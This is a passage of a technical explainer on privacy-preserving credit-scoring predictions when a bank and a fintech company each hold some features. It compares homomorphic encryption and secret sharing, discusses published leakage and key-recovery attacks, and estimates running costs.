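At x = 0.5 the polynomial gives 0.46 instead of 0.5, which may be close enough. At x = −3 it gives 2.8 instead of 0. The network's internal values therefore have to stay within the range the designer chose the polynomial for, and nobody can look at those values during a prediction to check.

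The logistic function has the same problem. *Is Vertical Logistic Regression Privacy-Preserving?* (Hu, Tang and colleagues, 2022) studies training protocols that replace it with 1/2 + z/4. For the bank's total of 0.5, this gives 0.625 instead of 0.622, but for a total of 3 it gives 1.25, which is not a probability. At prediction time, the bank can avoid the approximation by decrypting the total and applying the logistic function itself. Decrypting the total reveals nothing extra, since the bank could calculate it from the score anyway.

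Another way to avoid polynomials is to encrypt only the end of the network. In *HE-OFT* (Kanpak, Sav and Küpçü, 2026), the person asking for a prediction runs a public network on their own input and encrypts the resulting features. A server then applies the final linear layer, which remains encrypted. This system assumes that one party has the whole input, but a vertical system could divide the network in the same way. Each company would run its own part unencrypted and encrypt the resulting embedding, and only the head would run under encryption.

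### One encrypted record from several owners

If one company held the CKKS key, it could decrypt the other's features. *Secure Inference for Vertically Partitioned Data Using Multiparty Homomorphic Encryption* (Chen, Ju and colleagues, 2024) divides the key among the companies. The design has several clients, each with some of the features, a server with a trained neural network, and a coordinator that receives the prediction. The bank and the fintech company would be the clients, and a cloud provider could run the server. The server holds the whole network, whereas in the earlier examples each company kept its own part of the model.

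**Creating the keys.** Each client generates a secret key and a matching public key. The server adds the public keys to make a joint public key, which anyone can use to encrypt. The matching joint secret key is the sum of the clients' secret keys, and no one ever assembles it. In the simplified scheme, the bank's secret key might be 3 and the fintech company's 4, which makes the joint secret key 7. The coordinator generates a separate key pair of its own. The parties do this once and reuse the keys for later predictions.

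**Assembling the input.** The server needs one encrypted record, but each client has only part of it. Each client therefore puts zeros in the positions that belong to the other. For an applicant aged 25 with an income of 2,000, deposits of 8,000 and a shopping count of 3, the two vectors are

bank: (25, 2,000, 0, 0)

fintech company: (0, 0, 8,000, 3)

Both clients encrypt their vectors under the joint key, and the server adds the ciphertexts to get an encryption of (25, 2,000, 8,000, 3). The server can do this without knowing which client sent which ciphertext. Each client must know the positions of its own features and the structure of the network, because these determine how it arranges its numbers in the slots.

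The server evaluates the network on the encrypted record, using polynomials in place of the nonlinear functions. Every intermediate value stays encrypted. The weights can be encrypted too, so that the server learns the network's structure but not its parameters.

**Decrypting the score.** The server sends the encrypted score to all the clients. In the simplified scheme, decryption means subtracting 412 × 7, or 2,884. The bank can compute 412 × 3 = 1,236 and the fintech company 412 × 4 = 1,648, which add up to 2,884. If they sent these shares openly, an eavesdropper could add them up and read the score. The clients instead use key switching, which converts the score from encryption under the joint key to encryption under the coordinator's key, so that only the coordinator can read it.

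Chen and colleagues assume that every party follows the protocol. The table shows what each party learns if this holds and decryption does not leak the key.

| Party | What it learns | What stays hidden from it | If it colludes |
|---|---|---|---|
| A client | Its own features, whose record is requested and the network's structure | The other clients' features, the weights and the score | Clients can decrypt only if all of them join in; together they could then read the score and any encrypted weights |
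| The server | The network's structure, and the weights if they are not encrypted | All features, intermediate values and the score | Even with all clients but one, it lacks a share of the key |
| The coordinator | Which record is requested, and the score | The features, the weights and intermediate values | With the bank, it has both the score and the bank's features |

With only two clients, security against all but one of them means that neither the bank nor the fintech company can decrypt alone. This holds even if the server helps the bank. The coordinator is a greater risk because it has the score. In practice, the bank will often be the coordinator, since it wants the prediction.

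Yıldırım, Kaya and colleagues (2026), in *Combining Homomorphic Encryption and Differential Privacy in Federated Learning*, state that homomorphic encryption stops protecting information once someone decrypts it, so attacks on the released score remain possible. Chen and colleagues' design makes these attacks harder if the weights stay encrypted, because the bank cannot calculate and subtract its own contribution. The bank could still use a shadow model to attack the score.

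The parties can limit what a decrypted prediction reveals by processing it further before decryption. In Kanpak and colleagues' system, the server finds the highest-scoring class while the scores are still encrypted, and the clients return only that label to the person who asked. One reason is to protect the model, because someone who can choose the inputs and see the scores could recover a linear final layer with d features from d + 1 answers. The parties can also add noise to the encrypted prediction before decrypting it, a method Yıldırım and colleagues attribute to the earlier system POSEIDON.

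### Protocols that decrypt along the way

Keeping a whole computation encrypted is difficult, so many protocols encrypt some steps and decrypt the intermediate results. The clearest evidence that decrypting them leaks information comes from training, where the parties repeat the same steps many times.

Weng and colleagues studied a widely used protocol for training a logistic model. The bank encrypts its partial sum, adjusted for the labels, and sends it to the fintech company, which adds its own. Both companies multiply the encrypted total by their features and send the products to the coordinator. The coordinator decrypts the products to get the gradients, which show how to adjust the weights, and returns them. The companies exchange only ciphertexts with each other, but the coordinator can decrypt whatever it receives. In FATE, an open-source framework from the Chinese bank WeBank, a participant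 that colluded with the coordinator recovered 100% of the other side's training data.

Their second attack, which needed no coordinator, targeted SecureBoost, a protocol for training decision trees. The bank sends an encrypted number for each customer, and the fintech company groups the customers by the value of a feature, adds up the numbers in each group and returns the totals. The bank decrypts the totals to decide where to split the tree. A dishonest bank can choose numbers that reveal who is in each group. If it assigned 1, 2, 4 and 8 to four customers, for instance, a total of 5 would mean that the group contains the first and third. Weng and colleagues recovered the partial order of the customers' feature values with 100% accuracy when training a single tree. A model trained on this ordering was as accurate as one trained on the real data.

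Hu and colleagues showed that a logistic protocol can leak even if everyone follows it and nobody colludes. In each round, the bank receives its own gradient in decrypted form:

gradient = (1/4s) Σ f_i x_i

Here, s is the number of customers in the batch, x_i is the bank's features for customer i, and f_i is the joint model's weighted sum for that customer minus twice the label. The bank knows every x_i, so it can solve for each f_i if the batch has no more customers than the bank has features. It then removes its own weighted sum and the label, which leaves the fintech company's weighted sum for each customer. If the fintech company has only one feature, the bank can recover the feature itself. The fintech company can use the same attack to recover the bank's labels if the model's initial weights are small.

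Large batches block this attack, but Hu and colleagues found that a party could largely get around this limit by breaking the protocol. They recommend adding noise to the sensitive values before sending them.

These success rates do not carry over to a system that only makes predictions, because it has no gradients or labels to leak, but such a system can have the same weakness. If the companies encrypt their embeddings but let the bank decrypt them to run the next layer, the bank sees the embeddings as it would without encryption. Anyone assessing a system described as "encrypted" should therefore ask which values it decrypts before the final score and who receives them.

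### How a decrypted result can expose the key

CKKS has another weakness, which can affect systems that decrypt only the final score. In the simplified scheme, the ciphertext was (412, 3,386) and the decrypted result was 502. Anyone who sees both can calculate

3,386 − 502 = 2,884

2,884 / 412 = 7

which is the secret key. The attack works because the result includes the random error. If the key holder had released exactly 500, the attacker would be left with 2,886, which still contains the unknown error of 2. An attacker could guess such a small error here, but cryptographers believe that solving for thousands of coefficients with unknown errors is infeasible.

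Li and Micciancio (2021), in *On the Security of Homomorphic Encryption on Approximate Numbers*, discovered this problem and tested it on the main open-source CKKS libraries, including Microsoft's SEAL and IBM's HElib. They recovered keys after computations common in machine learning, such as variances and an approximation of the logistic function. In the variance tests, the attack succeeded in all 100 runs for almost every combination of settings, and recovering a key took seconds. The attacker only had to observe inputs, ciphertexts and results.

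The libraries had implemented CKKS correctly, and CKKS met the usual security standard, indistinguishability under chosen-plaintext attack (IND-CPA). Under this standard, an attacker chooses two messages, receives an encryption of one and must be unable to tell which one was encrypted. The attacker does not see any decrypted results. With an exact scheme, seeing them would not help the attacker, because someone who knows the inputs can already calculate the results. With CKKS, the decrypted result also reveals the error. Li and Micciancio therefore proposed a stricter standard, IND-CPA-D, which gives the attacker limited access to decryption.

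*Making CKKS More Secure*, a post from the open-source encryption project OpenFHE, describes several data owners who encrypt under one public key and receive a joint result. One of them might recover the secret key and decrypt everyone else's data. A bank that was both a client and the coordinator in Chen and colleagues' protocol would be in a similar position, because it would receive the encrypted score as a client and the decrypted score as coordinator. If it recovered the joint key, it could decrypt any of the fintech company's ciphertexts that it intercepted or got from the server, including those from earlier predictions.

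The remedy is to add enough fresh noise during decryption to hide the original error. Checri, Sirdey and colleagues explain in *On the practical CPAD security of "exact" and threshold FHE schemes* that systems with a shared key need this noise in every client's decryption share. In the simplified scheme, if the bank revealed its share of 1,236 without this noise, anyone could divide it by 412 to find the bank's secret key, 3. The standard proof of 128-bit security requires noise with a standard deviation 2⁶⁴ times that of the error already in the ciphertext.

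Library settings can fall far short of this. Version 5 of Lattigo, the library Chen and colleagues used, has a minimum standard deviation of 3.2 for this noise, which Checri and colleagues judge insufficient. Chen and colleagues' security proof meets the older standard, showing that ciphertexts reveal nothing to a group of colluding clients. It does not cover what a released score might reveal about the key. Anyone deploying their protocol would have to choose the noise separately.

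More noise means fewer accurate digits. Checri and colleagues conclude that existing multiparty versions of CKKS are either insecure or so noisy that they lose precision, which makes CKKS much less attractive for this purpose. The loss of precision may matter less for credit scoring, where a probability accurate to three digits is usually enough. A larger modulus also leaves more room for noise, but slows the computation.

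In *Securing Approximate Homomorphic Encryption Using Differential Privacy* (2022), Li, Micciancio and colleagues worked out how much added noise is enough to hide the error, given a bound on the error's size. The OpenFHE software applied their method to an estimate of the average error instead of the largest possible error, which saved precision. In *Key Recovery Attacks on Approximate Homomorphic Encryption with Non-Worst-Case Noise Flooding Countermeasures*, Guo, Nabokov and colleagues then recovered the key from a single shared result. An attacker who can choose some of the inputs, as the bank does in every prediction, can make the error so much larger than average that the added noise no longer hides it.

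Protection still depends on how the user configures the software. *Fully Homomorphic Encryption for Statistical Modeling* (2026) uses OpenFHE's default CKKS mode and does not claim to meet the stricter standard. To meet it, a user must turn on the added noise, estimate the error in a separate step and generate new keys for the real computation. The paper advises matching the noise to the exact computation and to the number of results the system will release.

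This noise protects the key, not the applicant, even though it can satisfy a form of differential privacy. Designers keep the noise small enough for the score to remain useful, so the bank can still infer deposits from the score.

Switching to a scheme with exact results does not always solve the problem. BFV, BGV and TFHE normally remove the error before releasing a result, but Checri and colleagues still recovered keys from several libraries that implement them. They added ciphertexts to themselves until the error grew large enough to cause a wrong answer, then worked backwards to its original size. HElib's version of BGV resisted the attack because it does not decrypt when its estimate of the error is too high. Paillier has no such error, which is one reason to prefer it when the joint model only needs a sum.

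### A server that breaks the protocol

Homomorphic encryption hides data from the server, but it does not guarantee that the server ran the right computation. The server could use the wrong model or return an encryption of an arbitrary number, and the coordinator would receive only a score.

The server could also attack the data. Kanpak and colleagues prove that their system needs an honest server, because the clients will decrypt a ciphertext without being able to tell what it contains. The same problem would affect Chen and colleagues' protocol. The server could send the clients the fintech company's encrypted features instead of the encrypted score. The clients would convert them to the coordinator's key as usual, and the coordinator could then read the applicant's deposits. If the bank is the coordinator, it would need only the server's cooperation to see them.

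A dishonest server may not need to see a decrypted result to learn about the key. *Reaction Attack on CKKS Deployments with Asymptotically Optimal Query Complexity* (Bian, Choe and colleagues, 2026) considers a client that checks whether each result is plausible and asks the server to try again if it is not. The server can test guesses about the key by observing whether the client asks for a retry.

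In the simplified scheme, the server adds 100,000 to the first half of the ciphertext and 100,000 times its guess to the second. If it guesses 7, the changes cancel out and the client still gets 0.502. If it guesses 6, the client gets −99.498 and rejects the result. Guessing a whole CKKS key this way would take far too long, but Bian and colleagues found a way to test one coefficient at a time, using the public keys that let a server rotate slots. They recovered the full key in every test, taking about 6,800 queries and 30 seconds for a key with 4,096 coefficients. Each query uses a different-looking ciphertext, so the client cannot detect the attack by checking for repeats.

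The noise that protects shared results is not designed to stop this attack, because the IND-CPA-D standard covers only ciphertexts from honest computations. Bian and colleagues tested the attack on a single client with its own key, not on a key divided among several companies. The attack works only if the server learns whether the client accepted each result, so a bank that checks its scores should keep the outcome of those checks from the server.

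## Computing the prediction with secure multiparty computation

With homomorphic encryption, one server computes on data it cannot read. Secure multiparty computation instead splits each number into random pieces and gives them to separate computers, which calculate on the pieces together. The data stays private unless enough of those computers combine their pieces, so a passive party's privacy depends on who runs them.

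### Adding and multiplying shares

Suppose the owner of the number 12 wants to split it between two servers, A and B, with all arithmetic modulo 101. The owner picks a random number from 0 to 100, say 40, and sends it to A. The owner then sends 73 to B, because 40 + 73 = 113, which is 12 modulo 101. Cryptographers call 40 and 73 additive shares of 12. A server that holds only one share learns nothing about the secret, because every number from 0 to 100 is equally consistent with that share. This is true however much computing power the server has, whereas enough computing power would break Paillier or CKKS.

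Servers can add shared numbers without exchanging any messages. In the running example, the partial sums 0.8 and −0.3 become 8 and −3 after scaling by 10, and −3 is 98 modulo 101. The bank might split 8 into 60 and 49, and the fintech company might split 98 into 31 and 67. Server A adds 60 and 31 to get 91, and Server B adds 49 and 67 to get 15. The bank receives both results, adds them to get 5, and scales back to 0.5, which gives the score of 0.622.

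Multiplication is harder, because the product of two sums includes terms that combine A's share of one number with B's share of the other. The standard solution, which *SecureRouter* (2026) describes, uses a Beaver triple, which consists of two random numbers, a and b, and their product, c. The servers hold shares of all three before any real data arrives. Suppose they want to multiply an applicant's deposits, x = 12, by a secret weight, y = 3.

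| Value | Server A's share | Server B's share |
|---|---|---|
| x = 12 | 40 | 73 |
| y = 3 | 30 | 74 |
| a = 7 | 50 | 58 |
| b = 2 | 20 | 83 |
| c = 14 | 90 | 25 |

Each server subtracts its share of a from its share of x and sends the other the result. These results are −10 and 15, so both servers learn that x − a = 5. They do the same with y and b, and learn that y − b = 1. The product they want is therefore

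xy = (a + 5)(b + 1) = c + 5b + a + 5

The servers can compute this from their shares, with only A adding the final 5:

A: 90 + 5 × 20 + 50 + 5 = 245, which is 43 modulo 101

B: 25 + 5 × 83 + 58 = 498, which is 94 modulo 101

These are shares of 36, because 43 + 94 = 137, which is 36 modulo 101. The servers saw 5 and 1, but those are only x and y shifted by random amounts that neither server knows.

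Anyone who knows that a is 7 can add the 5 and recover the deposits, so it matters who prepares the triples. *Kangaroo* (Xu, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) lists three options. A trusted third party can prepare them, or the servers can produce them themselves with either homomorphic encryption or oblivious transfer, a protocol in which one side receives one of several messages without the sender learning which.

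### Why comparisons and softmax take many rounds

A round is one exchange of messages that the servers must finish before they can continue. They can do thousands of multiplications in the same round if none depends on another's result. *High-Throughput and Scalable Secure Computation Protocols for Deep Learning* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) presents a protocol that multiplies a vector by a matrix in one round once the preparation is done.

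Comparisons are different because neither server can do them from its own share alone. To find out whether a shared number is positive, the servers must determine whether its shares add up to more than 101. If A holds 91, the number is 5 when B holds 15, but −5 when B holds 5.

One solution is to convert the shares into shared binary digits and add them with carries, as in written addition. Each carry depends on the one before it, so a simple protocol for 64-digit numbers needs about 64 steps in a row. Combining the carries in pairs, then the pairs in pairs, and so on, reduces this to about six. In Zhang and colleagues' protocol, the number of rounds for ReLU also grows with the logarithm of the number of digits. The servers could also use a garbled circuit, in which one party encrypts every step of a calculation on binary digits and the other works through it without learning the values.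 *VMask* (2025) notes that garbled circuits suit comparisons, while secret sharing is much more efficient for arithmetic.

Softmax requires exponentials and a division, which the servers cannot compute directly. Fenaux and colleagues explain that common software approximates both by repeating additions and multiplications. For example, the servers can replace e^z with (1 + z/256)^256, which takes eight squarings, one after another. At z = 1, this gives 2.713 instead of 2.718. To divide by s, they can start with a guess y for 1/s and repeatedly replace it with y(2 − sy), using two multiplications each time.

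The final softmax can often stay outside the protocol, like the logistic function under encryption. The servers release the differences between the class sums, which the bank could calculate from the scores anyway, and the bank applies softmax itself. This does not help with transformers, whose attention layers use softmax in the middle of the network, or when the bank should receive only the winning class.

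### Sharing features or embeddings

In the vertical case, each company splits its features into shares and sends one share of each feature to each server. The servers run the model on the shares and send their shares of the score to the bank. Two companies can also run the model themselves. In *EVA-S2PMLP* (2025), each of two parties holds some of the features and some of the parameters of a neural network, and each ends up with one share of the prediction. If only the bank should learn the score, the fintech company sends its share to the bank and the bank keeps its own.

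Running the whole network on shares is slow, so the companies can run their own parts as usual and secret-share only the embeddings, which the servers then use to compute the head. Fenaux and colleagues credit this design to a 2023 system called Falcon. In their tests, the head took 32 rounds of communication, whatever its size. Secret-sharing the embeddings also protects against attacks the bank could mount if it saw them. Liu and colleagues describe one such attack, which recovers yes-or-no features from the output of a single-layer local model even when the attacker does not know the model's weights.

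Computing only the head on shares can make the predictions less accurate. Fenaux and colleagues tested fraud detection on synthetic card data, with each customer's transactions divided among three clients. A transformer that ran entirely on shares was 86.9% accurate, compared with 74.2% when only the head ran on shares. They attribute the gap to the attention layers, which in the head-only version could compare each transaction only with others at the same client. The loss may be smaller when companies hold different features, as the bank and the fintech company do, but the layers outside the head would still miss any pattern that spans both companies' data.

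*N-Parties Private Structure and Parameter Learning for Sum-Product Networks* (2025) gives the usual definition of security for such protocols. A protocol is secure if a simulator, given only a party's own input and output, could produce everything that party sees while the protocol runs. The party therefore learns nothing from the messages that it couldn't learn from its input and output. Because the simulator receives the output, the definition covers only input privacy and doesn't limit what the output itself reveals.

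### Who computes, and how many may collude

Additive sharing requires every share to recover a secret, but other schemes require fewer. In Shamir secret sharing, the owner hides the secret in a random polynomial. To share 12 among three servers, the owner might choose the line 12 + 30x and give the servers its values at x = 1, 2 and 3, which are 42, 72 and 1 modulo 101. Any two servers can reconstruct the line and recover 12, but one server alone learns nothing about the secret.

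Multiplication is easier in this scheme because the servers do not need a Beaver triple. Each server multiplies its values from two such lines, and the results lie on a curve that contains the product and can be determined from three points. The servers still need a round of messages to turn the curve back into a line. In general, a scheme that withstands t colluding servers needs 2t + 1 servers to multiply this way, so most servers must be honest, which dishonest-majority protocols do not require.

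Zhang and colleagues report that most dishonest-majority protocols for deep learning involve two parties, while most honest-majority ones involve three or four and tolerate one corrupted party. Their design allows more parties and sends fewer messages by packing several secrets into one polynomial, but packing reduces the number of colluders it can withstand. With seven servers, it can withstand three colluders without packing, two when each polynomial holds two secrets, and one when each holds three.

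The table shows what it would take to read the fintech company's features if everyone follows the protocol and nobody leaks the triples.

| Who computes | Who could read the features by colluding |
|---|---|
| The bank and the fintech company | Nobody, because the fintech company keeps one of the two shares |
| Two outside servers | Both servers together |
| Three outside servers with a threshold of one | Any two of the servers |
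| Every participating company, with additive shares | Nobody, because even all the other companies together lack one share |

Outside servers are convenient when many companies take part, since each company only has to send its shares. Seo and colleagues use them to combine separately owned models, which the owners also split into shares. Their design assumes that no colluding group can see all the sensitive values.

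Wu, Cai and colleagues (2020), in *Privacy Preserving Vertical Federated Learning for Tree-based Models*, object that it is hard to ensure that outside servers do not collude and to convince every company that they will not. A passive party should also check whether the bank runs one of the servers, because in a three-server design the bank would then need only one other server to collude with it. Two companies seem safer computing the prediction themselves, if they have the resources, because neither has to trust an outsider with its features. However, if they get their triples from a third party, that party must not collude with the bank.

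### Private decision trees

Wu and colleagues' system, Pivot, evaluates decision trees whose features belong to different companies. Starting at the top of the tree and asking each feature's owner which branch to take would reveal the applicant's path, and therefore whether each feature along it is above or below a threshold.

Pivot's basic protocol hides the path but makes the tree itself public. Suppose the tree has three leaves:

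1. Age 30 or under, deposits of 5,000 or less: refuse (0)
2. Age 30 or under, deposits over 5,000: approve (1)
3. Age over 30: approve (1)

The applicant is 25 and has deposits of 8,000. The fintech company encrypts the list (0, 1, 1), which has a 0 for each leaf that the deposits rule out and a 1 for each of the others. The bank multiplies the third entry by 0 because the applicant is under 30, which leaves (0, 1, 0). It then multiplies each entry by the leaf's decision and adds the results, all under encryption, to get 1 for approval. The protocol uses a version of Paillier in which each company holds part of the private key, so neither can decrypt the result alone.

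With more than two companies, each company passes the list to the next. It must first add fresh randomness, because Paillier multiplies an encrypted number by 0 by raising the ciphertext to the power 0, which always gives 1. Without the randomness, the next company could see which leaves had been ruled out.

The basic protocol does not stop Luo and colleagues' path restriction attack, because the bank knows the whole tree. In this example, the bank could work out that the deposits are over 5,000. Wu and colleagues identified a related problem in which colluding companies can infer training data by sorting their own records with the public tree.

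Pivot's enhanced protocol hides the thresholds and the decisions at the leaves, but still reveals which feature each node tests. The companies convert these hidden values and the applicant's features into shares. At each node, they compare the feature with its threshold and give each branch a shared marker. They calculate this marker by multiplying the marker of the branch above by the result of the comparison. In the example, the branch for applicants aged 30 or under gets 1, and so does the branch below it for deposits over 5,000. Every other leaf gets 0. Because the companies evaluate every node, nobody can tell which path the applicant followed.

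Both protocols remain secure even if all but one of the companies collude, as long as the companies follow the protocol. The basic version needs only one joint decryption, while the enhanced version needs a secure comparison at every node. For a random forest, the basic version can convert the trees' encrypted decisions into shares and count the votes privately, so the bank sees only the winning decision, not how many trees voted for it.

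To convert an encrypted 12 into shares, each company adds an encrypted random number, say 30 from the bank and 50 from the fintech company. They decrypt the total, 92, which reveals nothing about the 12. The bank keeps 92 − 30 = 62 and the fintech company keeps −50, or 51 modulo 101, as their shares of 12. This conversion lets Pivot use encryption for additions and secret sharing for comparisons.

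Xu and colleagues' Kangaroo handles much larger forests. It divides private tree evaluation into three steps: selecting the feature for each node, comparing it with the threshold, and finding the right leaf. Some earlier protocols follow a single path, so a deeper tree takes more rounds. Others evaluate every node in a fixed number of rounds, but do more work as the forest grows. Kangaroo also uses a fixed number of rounds, but reduces the work by packing many nodes into one ciphertext and comparing them at once. It combines this packed encryption with secret sharing. On a forest with 969 trees and 411,825 nodes, it took about 60 milliseconds per tree, or roughly a minute in total.

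In Kangaroo, one client supplies all the features and a server owns the forest, so it is not a vertical system. Xu and colleagues say that such designs extend naturally to two outside servers. The bank and the fintech company could then each send shares of their own features, but nobody appears to have tested this. Xu and colleagues also warn that tree protocols designed for federated learning often fail to keep the features or the comparisons private. One protocol they cite compares unencrypted values.

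### Function secret sharing

Function secret sharing makes comparisons faster by moving most of the work to a preparation stage. Suppose the servers hold shares of x = 12 and need to check whether x is below 10. During preparation, a dealer picks a random mask, say 60, and gives the servers shares of it. Once the servers have their shares of x, each adds its share of the mask, and together they reveal only the masked value, 72.

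The dealer knew in advance that x would be below 10 exactly when the masked value was between 60 and 69. It could therefore have prepared a list of answers for all 101 possible masked values, split each answer into two bits that differ for "yes" and match for "no", and given one bit to each server. Both servers look up entry 72, where their bits match, so they now share the answer "no". Neither list on its own shows which entries mean "yes", so neither reveals the mask.

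For 64-bit numbers, such a list would have more than 10^19 entries. Function secret sharing compresses it into a short key, from which a server can calculate any entry it needs. Once the masked value is public, the comparison requires no further messages.

*FuseFSS* (Ma, Li and Schmid, 2026) applies this method to language models. Earlier systems used a separate, hand-designed protocol for each nonlinear function. FuseFSS instead describes each function as a set of intervals with a simple polynomial for each. For ReLU, the polynomial is 0 when x is negative and x otherwise. One set of keys gives the servers shares of the yes-or-no answers they need, and another gives them shares of the coefficients for the correct interval, without revealing which interval it is. The servers then evaluate the polynomial with Beaver triples. This made whole predictions 1.24 to 1.50 times faster than the best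 earlier system of this kind, with no loss of accuracy.

The servers must never reuse a mask. If they masked two people's deposits with the same number, the difference between the masked values would equal the difference between the deposits. The dealer could also expose the data by telling either server the mask, which that server could then subtract. Ma and colleagues assume that the two servers follow the protocol and do not collude.

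FuseFSS makes the model's weights public by default, since its purpose is to protect a user's prompt. In a vertical system, this would give the bank everything it needs for a white-box attack on the score. Ma and colleagues' method also works when the weights are secret-shared, which would avoid this.

### Hiding the model from the bank

Keeping the weights in shares, like encrypting them, prevents white-box attacks because these attacks require the weights. The bank cannot write an equation for the deposits without the fintech company's weights. The companies have to hide the weights from the start of training, because the bank could keep a copy of any it saw.

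Luo and colleagues acknowledge that hiding the model could mitigate their attacks, but object that the bank could then no longer interpret its predictions or check whether the model is reasonable, which is a serious drawback for a credit decision. Wu and colleagues describe the same trade-off in Pivot, which can also hide which feature each node tests and even which company owns that feature. Hiding more makes Pivot slower and its decisions harder to explain.

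Luo and colleagues suggest giving the bank, instead of the model, an explanation of how much each feature contributed to each prediction. They leave open whether such explanations would create new leaks, but for a linear model the explanations clearly would. If the bank learned that deposits contributed −0.2 and shopping −0.1, it would have a separate number for each feature instead of only their sum. It could then rank applicants by their deposits even without the weights, and calculate the deposits exactly if it had them. A general explanation of the model, tested on artificial applicants, would probably be safer, but it would not explain an individual refusal.

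The other objection is that the bank may be able to build a substitute for the hidden model. Jiang and colleagues showed with shadow models that a few known records can be enough when the model is small. When the attacker has no known records, Rassouli and colleagues consider the problem open except in special cases, such as a single hidden feature. *A Survey of Privacy Threats and Defense in Vertical Federated Learning* found no known way for an active party to extract a passive party's model without exchanging information.

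Jiang and colleagues assume that the bank knows its own part of the model. Hiding that part as well makes the substitute harder to build, but if the model is logistic, a dishonest bank could still recover its part. It could submit the same applicant again with income raised by 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1. If the total rose from 0.5 to 0.6, the weight on income would be 1. The bank could repeat this for each of its features to find all the weights in its part. The fintech company could detect this, because it would receive several requests for the same person.

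Hiding the model therefore helps most when the model is large, the bank has few known records and the fintech company limits repeated requests. The servers could also reveal less by adding noise to the result or applying the approval rule before returning it.

### Parties that cheat or collude

Protocols for semi-honest parties do not protect the result from a server that cheats. In the addition example, server A held 91 and server B held 15. If A added 10 to its share, the total would become 15 instead of 5, and the applicant's score would rise from 0.622 to 0.818. A could do this without knowing the original score, and the bank could not notice. Stronger protocols add checks that detect altered shares. Xu and colleagues note that several three-server protocols for decision trees can withstand a malicious server.

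These checks cannot detect false inputs. Catching those requires evidence from outside the protocol, such as an audit of the fintech company's records.

Servers can secretly combine their shares without changing any message, so no check can detect it. They can also do it long after the prediction if they keep the shares. Two servers that were independent when the companies signed the contract might later come under the same owner, or the same attacker might break into both. The companies can require the servers to delete their shares after each prediction, but cannot easily verify that the servers have done so.

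## What the cryptographic methods cost when features are split between parties

Fenaux and colleagues tested predictions on secret shares using the same fraud data and the same fast network, and measured 7 milliseconds per person for one system and nearly four hours for another. The faster system ran only the model's head on shares and handled 64 people at once, while the slower one ran a whole transformer on shares for one person. A buyer can predict much of this difference before building a system.

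### Estimating the time for one run

A run is one pass through the protocol, for one person or a batch of people. Its time is roughly

time = computation + (rounds × delay per round) + (data sent / bandwidth)

Fenaux and colleagues' measurements show how these terms compare. Their servers computed the head on shares for 64 customers at a time, over a simulated long-distance link with a round-trip delay of 40 ms and a bandwidth of 100 megabits (12.5 megabytes, or MB) per second.

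The smallest head took 32 rounds and sent 6.4 MB. At 12.5 MB per second, sending that much takes about half a second, but communication took 2.6 seconds, or 81 ms per round, so the servers spent most of that time waiting. The delay per round was twice the stated round trip, so an estimate based on the stated figure would have been too low. The largest head also took 32 rounds but sent 1,732 MB, which takes 139 seconds at the same bandwidth, almost exactly the measured 138 seconds. More bandwidth would therefore greatly speed up the largest head but barely help the smallest.

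The formula overestimates the total time when the servers can send data while they wait. For the second-smallest head, waiting accounts for about 2.6 seconds and sending for 2.4, but the two together took only 2.6 seconds.

Preparation adds to this. Some of it happens once, such as creating a joint encryption key. The servers must repeat the rest for every prediction, because they can use each Beaver triple or mask only once. Papers often give only the online time, which excludes this repeated preparation even though it can take longer than the prediction. When Zhang and colleagues ran LeNet, a small image-recognition network, among 11 parties over a long-distance link, preparation took 24 seconds and the prediction took 17.

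Batching reduces the average time per customer because everyone in the batch shares the same rounds. Over the long-distance link, Fenaux and colleagues' smallest head took 3.2 seconds for 64 customers, or 50 ms each. But each customer still waits the full 3.2 seconds, plus the time to fill the batch.

### What splitting the features adds

Cai, Fan and colleagues (2022), in *Accelerating Vertical Federated Learning*, looked for the bottlenecks in vertical training under Paillier encryption, using the FATE framework with four participants. Participants in horizontal training exchange only model updates, but in vertical training they also exchange intermediate values, which none of them may decrypt, so they have to calculate on ciphertexts. A Paillier ciphertext has at least 2,048 bits, compared with 8 or 16 for the number it encrypts, so the data grows about a hundredfold.

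When all the connections were equally good, computation took the most time. When some were slower, as they would be between real companies, communication took the most, because everyone had to wait for the slowest participant. Cai and colleagues reduced the waiting by reusing the slow participant's value from the previous round of training. This would not work for predictions, because the previous value belongs to a different applicant, so the bank has to wait for the fintech company.

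Splitting a record between clients also increases the amount of encrypted data they send. Each client in Chen and colleagues' protocol pads its features with zeros to the length of the whole record, so three clients together send about three times as much as a single owner would.

Splitting the features does not slow down the main calculation. The server adds the clients' ciphertexts into one encrypted record, and the time to run the network on that record does not depend on the number of clients. Chen and colleagues tested 2 to 14 clients and found that only setup, combining the inputs and decryption took longer as clients joined, each in proportion to their number. The same should hold for secret sharing, because the servers do the same work on a share whichever company sent it. Speed tests in which one party owns the whole input are therefore useful for estimating how long a vertical system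 will take, although they leave out the time needed to match the companies' records.

### Ten thousand predictions under homomorphic encryption

Chen and colleagues tested truly vertical prediction, with the columns of each handwritten-digit image split among three clients. Their neural network had only 1,198 parameters. They ran the system on four machines, each with eight processor cores and 16 gigabytes (GB) of memory.

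| Step | Time | Data sent |
|---|---|---|
| Setup, once for each group of companies | 54.5 s | 2,988 MB |
| Combining the inputs and running the network | 30.6 s | 154 MB |
| Decrypting the result | 7.3 s | 308 MB |

Encrypting the network's weights as well added only 1.3 seconds.

After setup, each prediction takes 38 seconds and 463 MB. Suppose the bank wants to score 10,000 applicants, one after another:

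38 s × 10,000 = 380,000 s, or about 105 hours

463 MB × 10,000 = 4.6 terabytes (TB)

Setup adds less than a minute and 3 GB, so it hardly matters unless the companies make only a few predictions or the group's membership keeps changing. Ten sets of servers working in parallel would cut the time to about 11 hours but would send just as much data. Sending 4.6 TB over a link of 100 megabits per second takes about 103 hours, however fast the servers are.

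Batching could change these figures considerably. With Chen and colleagues' settings, one ciphertext has room for 4,096 numbers, and their layout fills it with values from one record. A different layout would give each person a slot. The first ciphertext would hold the first pixel of 4,096 images, the second would hold the second pixel, and so on, so three runs would cover all 10,000 people. Each client would encrypt only its own features and would no longer need to pad them with zeros.

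Each of these runs would need much more computation and data transfer, because the server would have to handle 784 input ciphertexts, one for each pixel. If a run took 100 times as long as Chen and colleagues' and sent 100 times as much data, the whole job would still need only 3.2 hours and 139 GB of data transfer. These numbers are illustrative, since Chen and colleagues report no batched run, and the server might run out of memory first. Each run would also take over an hour, so every score would take at least that long. This could suit a bank that rescores all its customers overnight, but it would be too slow for approving card payments.

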